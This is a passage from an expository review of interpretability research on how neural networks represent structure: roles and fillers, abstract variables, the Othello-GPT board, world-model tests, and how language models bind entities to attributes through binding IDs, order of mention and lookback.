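Many of the roles were also interpretable. The word "and" always had role 30. Role 17 appeared only in commands containing "after", and in those commands role 8 went to the last word before "after", the position where "twice" or "thrice" would be. These roles differ somewhat from the linguist's agent and patient. A role can depend on a word elsewhere in the command, and the network that assigns the roles takes the words as input and does some of the parsing itself, so a good fit could partly reflect that parsing, as it could with a powerful probe.

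The second experiment removes much of this worry. Soulos and colleagues took the original encoder's vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the binding for "opposite" and added the binding for "around" in the same role. The decoder should then output the actions for "jump around left", alternating left turns and jumps. They also made several such replacements in a row, and the output changed as predicted with high accuracy. This comes close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, because changing one constituent changes behaviour in the way its place in the structure implies.

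The replacements excluded "and" and "after" because changing either word would change many roles at once. The result is therefore better evidence about swapping words within a fixed sentence structure than about changing the structure. It also doesn't extend to the four sentence encoders. Soulos and colleagues retested these with learned roles and still found no evidence of compositional structure. They left out transformers because the method needs one vector for the whole input, and transformers keep one for every token.

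### Abstract variables in Llama

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer, Llama3-70B, without fitting a tensor product. The model was given two complete examples of randomly chosen words arranged by one of two rules, ABA or ABB, and had to finish a third. It was right 95% of the time, although the words themselves gave no clue to the rule.

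Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head together supply the missing word. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within an example and mark the last one as an A or a B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. In later layers, retrieval heads retrieve the word that the predicted letter stands for in the unfinished example.

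They used an interchange intervention to test whether symbol abstraction heads carry a word or the letter for its role in the pattern. With one example instead of two, the base prompt could be "fig oak fig, elm ink", which follows the rule ABA and should continue with "elm". The source prompt is "oak fig fig, ink elm", which follows ABB and should also continue with "elm". Both examples end in "fig", but that "fig" is an A in the base and a B in the source. The intervention patches a head's output at that "fig" from the source into the base. The model should still answer "elm" if the head carries only the word, but should switch to "ink" if the head carries the letter, because it would then treat the base example as ABB. Copying a finished answer from the source could not produce "ink", since the right answer to both prompts is "elm".

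The patches moved the output in the predicted direction, and relatively few heads produced most of the effect. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three types quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero. As a control, Yang and colleagues disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, and a similar effect required disabling almost all of them. The outputs of the first two types of head were grouped mainly by letter but retained some information about the particular word, so the variables are not perfectly abstract.

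The tests also cannot distinguish a head that encodes "this word is a B" from one that encodes "the rule is ABB", because the task has only two rules, and the last item is always an A under one and always a B under the other. The scores for symbolic induction heads correlate strongly (r = 0.82) with those for heads known to produce function vectors, which are activations that encode what task a set of examples illustrates. Yang and colleagues interpret this correlation as a sign that function vectors can carry out symbolic computation, but it is equally consistent with heads that encode the rule. Rules such as ABBA and ABCA could separate the two interpretations, since they are different rules that both end in an A.

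### Swapping roles in networks trained from scratch

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns of made-up tokens. Each prompt contained one complete example and one to finish. The transformers had symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds of head. Instead, the two tokens of the unfinished example seemed to occupy separate subspaces for A and B, and later layers rotated these subspaces so that the right token could be read out.

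Li and Webb trained a linear probe to identify the correct answer under one rule, then tested it under another, using prompts that always ended with the same two tokens. In the first five layers, the probe always chose the token in the role that had been correct during training, which was wrong under the new rule. From the eighth layer on, it always chose the correct answer. This is closer to evidence that the network stores fillers in roles than evidence that it encodes the rule alone, but it doesn't test new fillers because the two tokens never changed.

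Their intervention is easy to write down. Let z be the residual stream at the last token of the complete example. Average z over many ABA prompts to get e_A, and over ABB prompts built from the same tokens to get e_B. Because the tokens match, the difference between the averages should reflect only the rule or role. Then, on a new ABA prompt, replace z at every layer with

z − e_A + e_B

and do the reverse on an ABB prompt. If z is roughly a part for the token plus a part for the role, this changes the role and leaves the token alone. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires.

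The flip rate was near 0% with 200 different training examples and 100% with 100,000. But the networks trained on few examples also failed the ordinary test, so Li and Webb looked for a case in which networks did well without a role code. They restricted some tokens to appear only as A or only as B during training. When they restricted every token this way, the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%, while accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum. A network could answer those prompts by learning which tokens were A-tokens and which were B-tokens, so success on them doesn't show that it uses abstract roles.

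The contrast is a little less clean than it looks because these flip rates come from prompts that reversed the tokens' usual roles. A near-zero rate on those prompts means that the edit did not work independently of the usual roles, but it might still have worked on ordinary prompts. A vocabulary of 100 tokens with no bias avoids this problem. With that vocabulary, the network's flip rate was only 5% when it first reached 95% accuracy, but rose sharply with much longer training. When the network was trained on ten rules, its flip rate was already 95% by the time it reached the same accuracy. So two networks with similar accuracy can work quite differently inside, and so can one network at two points in its training.

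Networks can learn abstract roles despite token bias. With a vocabulary of 10,000, networks answered correctly on prompts with reversed roles even when each token had appeared in only one role during training. Li and Webb conclude that diverse data drives the development of mechanisms for abstract roles. They also found a similar but weaker effect of token bias in a task that pairs entities with attributes.

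The architecture mattered much less. Transformers stripped of features that seem useful for symbols had flip rates of about 90% to 100%. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention and receives all the token vectors joined into one, had a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer to reach its best accuracy. The perceptron result is weaker evidence about roles than the transformer result because a perceptron has no separate stream for each token. Li and Webb had to add the difference to its entire hidden vector, so the edit can't show where the network stores the role. How the perceptron does the computation is still unknown.

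## Board squares in a network trained on Othello moves

A game board has many more places than a three-place pattern such as ABA, and a short program can work out what is on each square after any list of moves. Researchers can therefore check a probe against the actual board and calculate in advance what effect an edit should have. Othello is their best-studied example.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All trapped discs then flip to the other colour. Discs never move or leave the board.

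### Decoding and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are occupied at the start. The input did not specify that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without games that opened on C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

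Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

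The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. But a nonlinear probe can do more computation of its own. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that such a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules of Othello during its own training, and compute the board itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same caution. The untrained network provides some evidence against this possibility, because the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time there, but editing the activations provides better evidence.

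To edit a square, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x until the probe read the board they wanted:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss on the desired board and α is the step size. They did this at the last move, from layer 4 onwards, because later layers could otherwise bring back the old board from activations they had not edited. If N moves are legal on the edited board, the network's N most probable moves should be exactly those. The score counts the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that are missing. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

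The result on unreachable boards is the most informative about structure, because a network that stored a separate entry for each board encountered in training would have no entry for these boards. The experiment compared the edit with no edit rather than with a random edit of the same size, but a random edit is very unlikely to produce the right set of moves.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

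Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probe had failed because of its labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" for the discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's.

An example game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which flips D5. White answers with C4, which flips D4.

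| Square | After C5, White to move | After C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | empty | white, yours |
| C5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D4 | black, yours | white, yours |
| D5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| E5 | black, yours | black, mine |

The disc on D4 flips but stays "yours", while the disc on E4 goes from "mine" to "yours" without anyone touching it. The two vocabularies therefore disagree about what changed, but they carry the same information. Let c be 1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The relative label is then

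m = t × c, and, because t × t = 1, c = t × m.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate in either direction without losing information. For example, after C5, t = −1, so the black disc on D4 has m = −1, which means "yours".

The multiplication explains why the linear probe did poorly. An occupied square is black exactly when t and m are equal, and no weighted sum of the two can pick out equality. If the network stores m and t in separate directions, a linear probe for colour can still identify the empty squares, but it has to guess the colour of the occupied ones. It would then be right on about 53% + 47%/2 ≈ 77% of squares, which is close to the 75% measured for the linear probe for black, white and empty.

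With the new labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, slightly better than the nonlinear probe's 98.7% with the old labels. Guessing each square's most common state gets 61.8%, so the 37% or less that Nanda and colleagues report for a probe on an untrained network is a weak baseline. Li and colleagues' probes on their untrained network were right about three-quarters of the time, which is a stronger baseline, but those probes used the old labels. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports 99.4% with the new labels on 1,000 held-out games.

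Nanda and colleagues also used a simpler edit, adding a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

These edits alone can't show whether the network represents squares as "mine" and "yours" or as black and white, because on any given turn an edit towards "mine" is also an edit towards a colour. The evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that a single direction works whoever is to move, whereas a direction for "black" would have to reverse after every move. Some attention heads also attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which is evidence that doesn't depend on a probe's labels.

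So two descriptions with the same content can differ in how well they fit a network, and an experiment can measure the difference. Whether such an experiment could settle the philosophical question about equivalent ontologies, which Quine made famous, is a separate issue. The result also depends on reading the network's activations linearly. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions", and imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation.

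### Squares or discs

The probes and edits support the claim that the network keeps 64 variables, one per square, each with three possible values. Nothing in Othello could distinguish this claim from the stronger one that the network represents discs as objects, because a disc stays on its square for the whole game. Once E4 is filled, "the disc on E4" and "whatever is on E4" always refer to the same thing.

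Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the variables share parts. A linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each pair of a square and a state. Their probe instead has a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state and a linear map from the activation to a matrix B, and scores a pair as

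score(square s, state c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

This is Smolensky's scheme with squares as roles and states as fillers. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, the probe was 99% accurate with only 58% as many parameters as the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to the same size with a general method reduced its accuracy to 85%, so the first probe's accuracy at this size comes from the division into squares and states, not merely from redundancy among the 192 directions.

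The vectors for the squares also reflected the shape of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in similarity between squares. The figure was 24% when Lee and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to random codes for real boards, and 3% when they fitted it to activations from boards with random colours. Edits based on the factored probe brought errors close to zero, but Lee and colleagues tried ten edit strengths on each test case, which may make the result look better than it is.

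Lee and colleagues don't claim that Othello-GPT itself uses tensor products or separate subspaces for squares and colours. Since the roles in their probe are squares, the result supports saying that the network represents variables with a shared set of values, but not that it represents discs.

Researchers would need a game in which discs can trade places to separate the two readings. If two black discs swapped squares, a network that represents the board as 64 three-valued variables would be in the same state as before, but a network that tracks discs would be in a different one. The rules would have to make this difference matter, for example by letting the disc that started on D4 jump two squares. A researcher could then edit the network's representation of which disc is which, without changing the colours, and check whether the network assigns the jump to the right disc.

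There seems to be no published test of this kind on a board game. Chess is a better setting than Othello because its pieces move, but in the chess experiments that *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) summarises, researchers decode and edit which piece stands on which square, which is still a fact about squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess network Leela represents future optimal moves, and that in some positions its output depends on them. Leela's designers gave it one token per square, so the division into squares was built into the network.

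### Many local rules

Researchers who reverse-engineered Othello-GPT in 2024 found that it seems to compute the board using many rules, each covering a small area. One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just played A4 and B4 and C4 already hold discs. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. It applies only to those squares, so other neurons must handle the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

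This makes it harder to argue from an accurate board probe that the network has learned the rules of Othello. It is less of a problem for the claim that the network represents squares, because the local rules still update the internal board state that the probes decode. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. Local rules may also be hard to avoid. Nanda and colleagues point out that replaying a game move by move would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight. Even a compact algorithm might look like many small checks if the network has to run them all at once.

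The local rules are evidence against the stronger claim that the network represents a relation with reusable slots. "Lies between two enemy discs" is a relation with three slots, and it holds in the same way everywhere on the board. A network with a separate neuron for each location has something closer to the table of combinations than to such a relation. This conclusion is tentative because the 2024 project could not rule out that the network also contains a general algorithm.

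The board also doesn't fully explain the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves increasingly often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. The network may have a shortcut for late positions, where most empty squares are legal moves. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of the game, so the board seems to matter even when a shortcut is available.

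### Tests of a coherent world model

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Its example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

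The tests look at longer continuations. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether it allows at least one different continuation after two lists that lead to different states. Transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan did badly on these tests. One trained on shortest paths chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe found the current intersection in 91% of cases, but its compression score was 0.10 out of 1. When detours forced it off its route at half of the turns, it never completed a valid trip.

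Othello-GPT did well on both of these tests when trained on random legal games, and it completed near-perfect games despite detours, but its counterpart trained on championship games failed. The results from 2022 already suggest this difference, although Vafa and colleagues say that earlier measures didn't reveal it. The championship network made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, against 0.01% for the random-game network, and its nonlinear probe had more than five times the error rate. The tests also depend on how probable a move must be to count as allowed. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises this threshold as sensitive and proposes a method that uses adversarial sequences instead, but agrees that probes can wrongly suggest a sound world model.

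The later challenge, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), is harder to answer. The paper tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. The researchers assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at its predictions for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for different boards. Each of these two behaviors is scored from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1.

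Training a transformer on Othello moves barely changed the first score (0.708 without it, 0.703 with it) and lowered the second from 0.843 to 0.624. In the other four architectures Vafa and colleagues tried, the first score rose but the second fell. The networks tended to group together different boards that had the same legal moves. When a network was trained to output the board itself, the boards it got wrong often still had exactly the same legal moves as the correct ones.

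This suggests that the networks keep "enough of" the board for their task and don't automatically use all of it elsewhere, but it is not a direct test of Othello-GPT. The study reports that its Othello networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time, far less often than Othello-GPT's. The random labels also don't reflect similarities between boards. A network that stores squares separately would naturally treat two boards that differ by one disc as similar, and the second score penalises that. Further training also changes the network's weights, so the test measures which functions the network learns easily, whereas a probe measures what its activations contain before that training.

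This test checks only whether two states are the same, so it gives identical results for "black and white" and "mine and yours" encodings. That makes it a fairer test of a network whose encoding nobody has guessed, but it can't show how the network encodes the board.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the original result to more networks. They trained seven language models, including T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar features of the board.

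### What a known ground truth adds

Some of this dispute is about the meaning of "world model". In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define the term by a network's internals and explicitly not by its behaviour, which is how Vafa and colleagues define it. They argue that a program could perfectly predict the next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the list of moves in a table, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game.

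Split the network in two, so that f₁ turns the input into an activation and f₂ turns the activation into the output. Let w be the true state of the world, α(w) the input that it produces, and φ(w) a simplified description of it, such as the board. The activation contains a world model if there is a simple function g, for instance a linear probe, with

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

The model is learned only if no equally simple function computes φ(w) from the input, and emergent only if none computes it from the output. It is causal if its value determines some aspect of the output, which researchers check by editing the value. In practice, these conditions need only hold approximately.

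Othello-GPT's board fits the definition, except that the "empty" part of the board is not learned in this sense. A square is occupied if its token is in the list of moves, which is a linear function of the input. The learned part is whose disc is on an occupied square, because that depends on all the flips. The definition also allows a world model to explain only part of a network's behaviour, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention Othello-GPT's heuristics as an example. A network can therefore meet their definition and fail the tests by Vafa and colleagues without contradiction.

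Knowing the true states also allows a better control. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the robot's first and last positions but not the ones in between. Jin and Rinard then trained one probe to read the true intermediate states and another to read the states that would have followed if the commands had different meanings, for instance if "turn right" made the robot turn left. The two tasks are equally hard for a probe to learn, so if the first probe is more accurate, the difference must come from what the network learned.

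Probe accuracy was higher for the true states than for the control, but accuracy alone was a misleading measure of the network's contribution. For intermediate states at program lengths that had appeared in training, a probe with two hidden layers was about 51% accurate, 15 points above its control. For other lengths, it was about 58% accurate but only 7 points above its control.

The same control would suit Othello. One could change the rule for which discs flip, compute the boards that the same moves would then produce, and fit a second set of probes to those boards. *MetaOthello* (2026) provides some of what this requires, since it trains transformers on single games and on mixtures of games and fits board probes to them. Ordinary text seldom allows this control. Jin and Rinard note that it is hard to say what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

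## How language models bind an entity to its attribute

Othello has the same 64 squares in every game, so a network can learn a permanent place for each one during training. Ordinary text has no fixed set of entities. A language model that is given "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam" can't have stored in its weights what this particular Ann loves. If it answers "What does Ann love?" correctly, its activations must somehow tie Ann to pie.

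### Content and tag

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that a model marks both members of a pair with the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID. Number the pairs in a text k = 0, 1 and so on. The activations at an entity e and an attribute a in pair k are then

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

where f is a vector for the content (Ann or pie) and b is a tag for the pair. Ann and pie share the ID 0, though the tag vectors b_E(0) and b_A(0) may differ from each other. To answer a question about Ann, the model retrieves the attribute whose ID matches hers.

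The main experiments used a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters and sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France". Feng and Steinhardt also tested names paired with foods, so Ann and Pete can replace Alice and Bob here.

The content swap replaces only the activations at "pie" with those at "ale" from another text, "Tom loves ale, Sue loves tea". Ale is also in the first pair of its text, so it has the same tag as pie. The answer to "What does Ann love?" should therefore change from "pie" to "ale", while the answer for Pete should stay "jam". The model gave the new item a high probability for the first entity and kept its answer for the second. When Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the name, the model answered a question about the new name with the new item. When asked about the old name, it spread the probability roughly evenly over the candidates.

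The tag swap is a more direct test of binding because it leaves the content alone. It needs the difference between the two tags, which Feng and Steinhardt estimated from 500 samples. They subtracted the average activation at first attributes from the average at second attributes. Any attribute can appear in either place, so the content cancels out and leaves Δ = b_A(1) − b_A(0). The edit is then

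pie: f_A(pie) + b_A(0) + Δ = f_A(pie) + b_A(1)

jam: f_A(jam) + b_A(1) − Δ = f_A(jam) + b_A(0)

Jam now has Ann's ID, so the answer to "What does Ann love?" should be "jam", although the text is the same. The table shows the share of questions about the first and second entity on which the model still chose the original attribute, using the texts about countries.

| Edit | Predicted answer for Ann | Original answer kept | With random vectors instead |
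|---|---|---|---|
| None | pie | 99%, 100% | |
| Swap the foods' tags | jam | 0%, 3% | 98%, 100% |
| Swap the names' tags | jam | 0%, 1% | 98%, 100% |
| Swap both | pie | 97%, 99% | 97%, 100% |

The score compares only the two attributes in the text, so 0% means the model ranked the other one higher every time. An edit that merely damaged the binding would have produced a score near 50%. The last row is the most convincing, since two harmful edits would not normally undo each other's damage.

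If the clauses swap places, Ann and pie both get ID 1, so their IDs change but still match. If only the foods swap places, Ann's ID matches jam's instead. The model's representation of the fact that Ann loves pie therefore depends on a match between the IDs in two activations, and neither ID represents it alone.

Tags estimated from one task also work in another. With three pairs in the text, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33%), and then put in tags from a different task. Tags from texts about people and foods raised accuracy on the countries task to 80%, and tags from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 71%. The task's own tags gave 88%, and random vectors gave 31%. A table with an entry for each combination of name and country couldn't produce this transfer. But if a tag from "likes eating" works for "lives in the capital city of", it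 can't represent either relation.

Models also use methods other than binding IDs. In a multiple-choice task where the text assigned letters to "Positive" and "Negative", a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored the letter and the option together at the end of the option. Swapping the activations there alone changed almost every pairing, which shouldn't happen if those activations held only the option and a tag.

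### Order of mention

Feng and Steinhardt found that a tag is not simply a token's position. When they altered the position encoding so that the model treated the two entities as if they had swapped places, the answers hardly changed. The tag could still record the order in which the model first processed the pairs, because an activation keeps its tag when its encoded position changes.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a direction that does record this order. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes. They collected the activations at the box's label in the question ("Z" in "Box Z contains the") and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), one direction arranged the boxes by order of mention.

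Dai and colleagues moved the activation of the first box along this direction in equal steps. One text listed the objects in the order coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and Box Z held the coffee. One step changed the answer to "stone", and two or three steps changed it to "map". Four, five and six steps gave "string", "watch" and "meat", so the model skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain this by saying that each place in the order occupies a range along the direction, so a step may be too short to leave a range or long enough to jump over one.

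To check that the direction encodes order rather than token position, they put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which shifts every token in the list without changing the order. The direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with filler length.

In another control, which is more of a problem for structural claims, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes had no relation, for example by saying that the bell and Box F "are scattered around". The objects and boxes still lined up along the direction almost as well as before. The researchers conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and contains little about the relation. Two items can evidently have matching order numbers even when the text doesn't relate them, so a match is not enough to represent that the bell is in the box.

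### Lookback

Matching numbers are useful only if the model can get from one to the other. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention could do this. The model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as "first". One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to some content, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses and retrieves the payload whose address matches.

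Suppose "first" is (1, 0) and "second" is (0, 1). The question "What does Ann love?" puts the pointer (1, 0) at the last token. Its dot product with the address at "pie" is 1 and with the address at "jam" is 0, so most of the attention goes to "pie". In a real model, the pointer and the matching address don't need to be identical, as long as their dot product is high after the attention head transforms them.

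Prakash and colleagues tested this on stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds. In Llama-3-70B, the process seems to go as follows:

1. In layers 20–34, the characters' and containers' tokens hold numbers for their order of mention.
2. By layers 33–38, the drink's token has copies of the character's and container's numbers as an address, and its own order number as the payload.
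3. The question puts the same numbers at the last token as pointers, and attention retrieves the number of the right drink.
4. The last token holds this number in layers 34–52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses it to retrieve the word itself.

The best evidence comes from an interchange intervention that patches the last token's activation from a source story into a base story. The base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and its right answer is "coffee". The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has new drinks, so its right answer is "tea", the first drink. If the last token holds a finished answer, patching should produce "tea". If it holds the drink's position, "first", patching should produce "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea".

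A drink's token that holds numbers for a character and a container looks more like a tuple than a pair of matching tags does. But in these stories the first character always uses the first container and the first drink, so the three numbers normally agree, and a single number for the whole sentence could largely replace them. The stories also had only two characters, and Prakash and colleagues used 80 examples that the model had already answered correctly.

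### Three mechanisms in longer lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked whether order of mention is still enough when the list has up to 20 clauses. They compare three things that the last token might hold just before the model retrieves an answer:

- In the **positional** mechanism, it holds the number of the clause that the question is about.
- In the **lexical** mechanism, it holds the word in the question, such as "Ann", and the model retrieves whatever the text binds to that word.
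- In the **reflexive** mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer's own token.

The reflexive mechanism helps when the answer comes before the word used in the question. For "Who loves pie?", a lookup by the word "pie" has nothing to match at "Ann", because the vector there can't contain anything about the pie, which comes later. But the vector at "pie" can contain a pointer back to Ann, which the model can use to answer the question.

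To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts in which each one predicts a different word:

| Clause | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann – ale | Joe – ale |
| 2 | Joe – jam | Ann – pie |
| 3 | Pete – pie | Pete – jam |
| 4 | Tim – tea | Tim – tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The experiment patched the residual stream at the last token from the source into the base. If the patched activation holds "clause 2", the answer should be "jam", the second food in the base. If it holds "Ann", the answer should be "ale", which Ann loves in the base. If it holds a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If it holds nothing relevant, the answer should still be "tea".

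"Pie" is also the finished answer to the source question, so this design alone can't distinguish a pointer from an answer. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the source so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the base. A finished answer would still produce "cod", while a pointer to it would have nothing to retrieve in the base. The model didn't output "cod" when they patched the same layer as before. It did when they patched one layer later, so the earlier result wasn't due to a general inability to output words missing from the text.

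Given 20 clauses, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) relied almost entirely on position for the first and last clauses. For the middle clauses, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from clauses near the indicated one, as if the model had only an approximate clause number. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more exact and had more influence in the middle. The reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer was at the start of its clause, and the lexical mechanism dominated when it was at the end.

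They summarised this in a formula for the score of the answer in clause i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve centered on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the place in the list. Each of the other terms adds to a single clause. The weights w and the width σ come from fitting the formula to the patching results.

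The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. The paper's abstract reports this as "95% agreement". Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the probabilities over 150 interventions for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R before comparing them with the predictions, so the figure is not the share of individual answers that the formula gets right.

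The older view, that the model selects exactly clause i_P, scored only 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely. Position matters more than this comparison suggests, because a bell curve for position, without the other two mechanisms, scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer was in its clause. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing the clause number to be imprecise.

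The general pattern appeared in all nine models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, but only two models on all ten. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also reports that position is a weak signal in the middle of the list for Gemma 2. With about 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, the lexical mechanism became weaker and the clause number even less precise. This may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

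There is also evidence for separate mechanisms inside attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) found one subspace for order and another for word identity in the vectors that heads compare. Editing either one moved some of the attention to a different box, and editing both moved most of it. Editing random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

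In ordinary text, the three mechanisms point to the same clause, so correct answers can't show which one the model used or whether any of them tracks Ann herself.

### A place in the text or an individual

These experiments are strong evidence that models mark which items belong together. Changing the marks changes the answers as predicted, random changes mostly don't, and the marks work with new names and foods. It is less clear whether the model represents Ann herself, because "first clause" is a place in a list, and "Ann" in the lexical mechanism may be only a word.

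One could object that a system represents an object by having an index that leads to the right individual. The variable x in a logical formula doesn't resemble Ann either. Discourse representation theory, a linguistic theory that *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) discusses alongside binding IDs, treats individuals in a similar way. It represents "Ann loves pie" by introducing two discourse referents, x and y, and then adding that x has the name Ann, y is pie and x loves y. The referents have no content of their own. If such a theory can represent individuals, a binding ID's lack of content is not a reason to deny that a model does.

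An experiment by Feng and Steinhardt gives this argument some support. In the text "Carol from Italy likes arts. Carol from Japan likes hunting", the two women have the same name. Swapping the tags on the countries or the hobbies still reversed the answers almost perfectly, so the tags can distinguish the two women. But the two Carols are also in different clauses, and a clause number would distinguish them just as well.

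To tell an index for a person from an index for a place, a text has to mention one person in several places. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, comes closest to this test. Zhou studies the state at the last token of the question and proposes that, for a text C and a question q about its p-th fact,

h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + ε

where c_C depends on the text, ε is a small error, and a_p is a "fact address" that is the same for every text. The difference a_2 − a_1, estimated from other texts, should then turn a question about the first fact into one about the second. With four facts to choose from, such edits selected the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 and 36% in Llama 3.1. Random directions did so in at most 0.01%.

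The addresses correspond to the order of the facts, not the order of the people. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In 96% to 99% of cases, the states for such questions were closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position. Alice and Bob also share an address, which suggests that an address doesn't stand for an individual.

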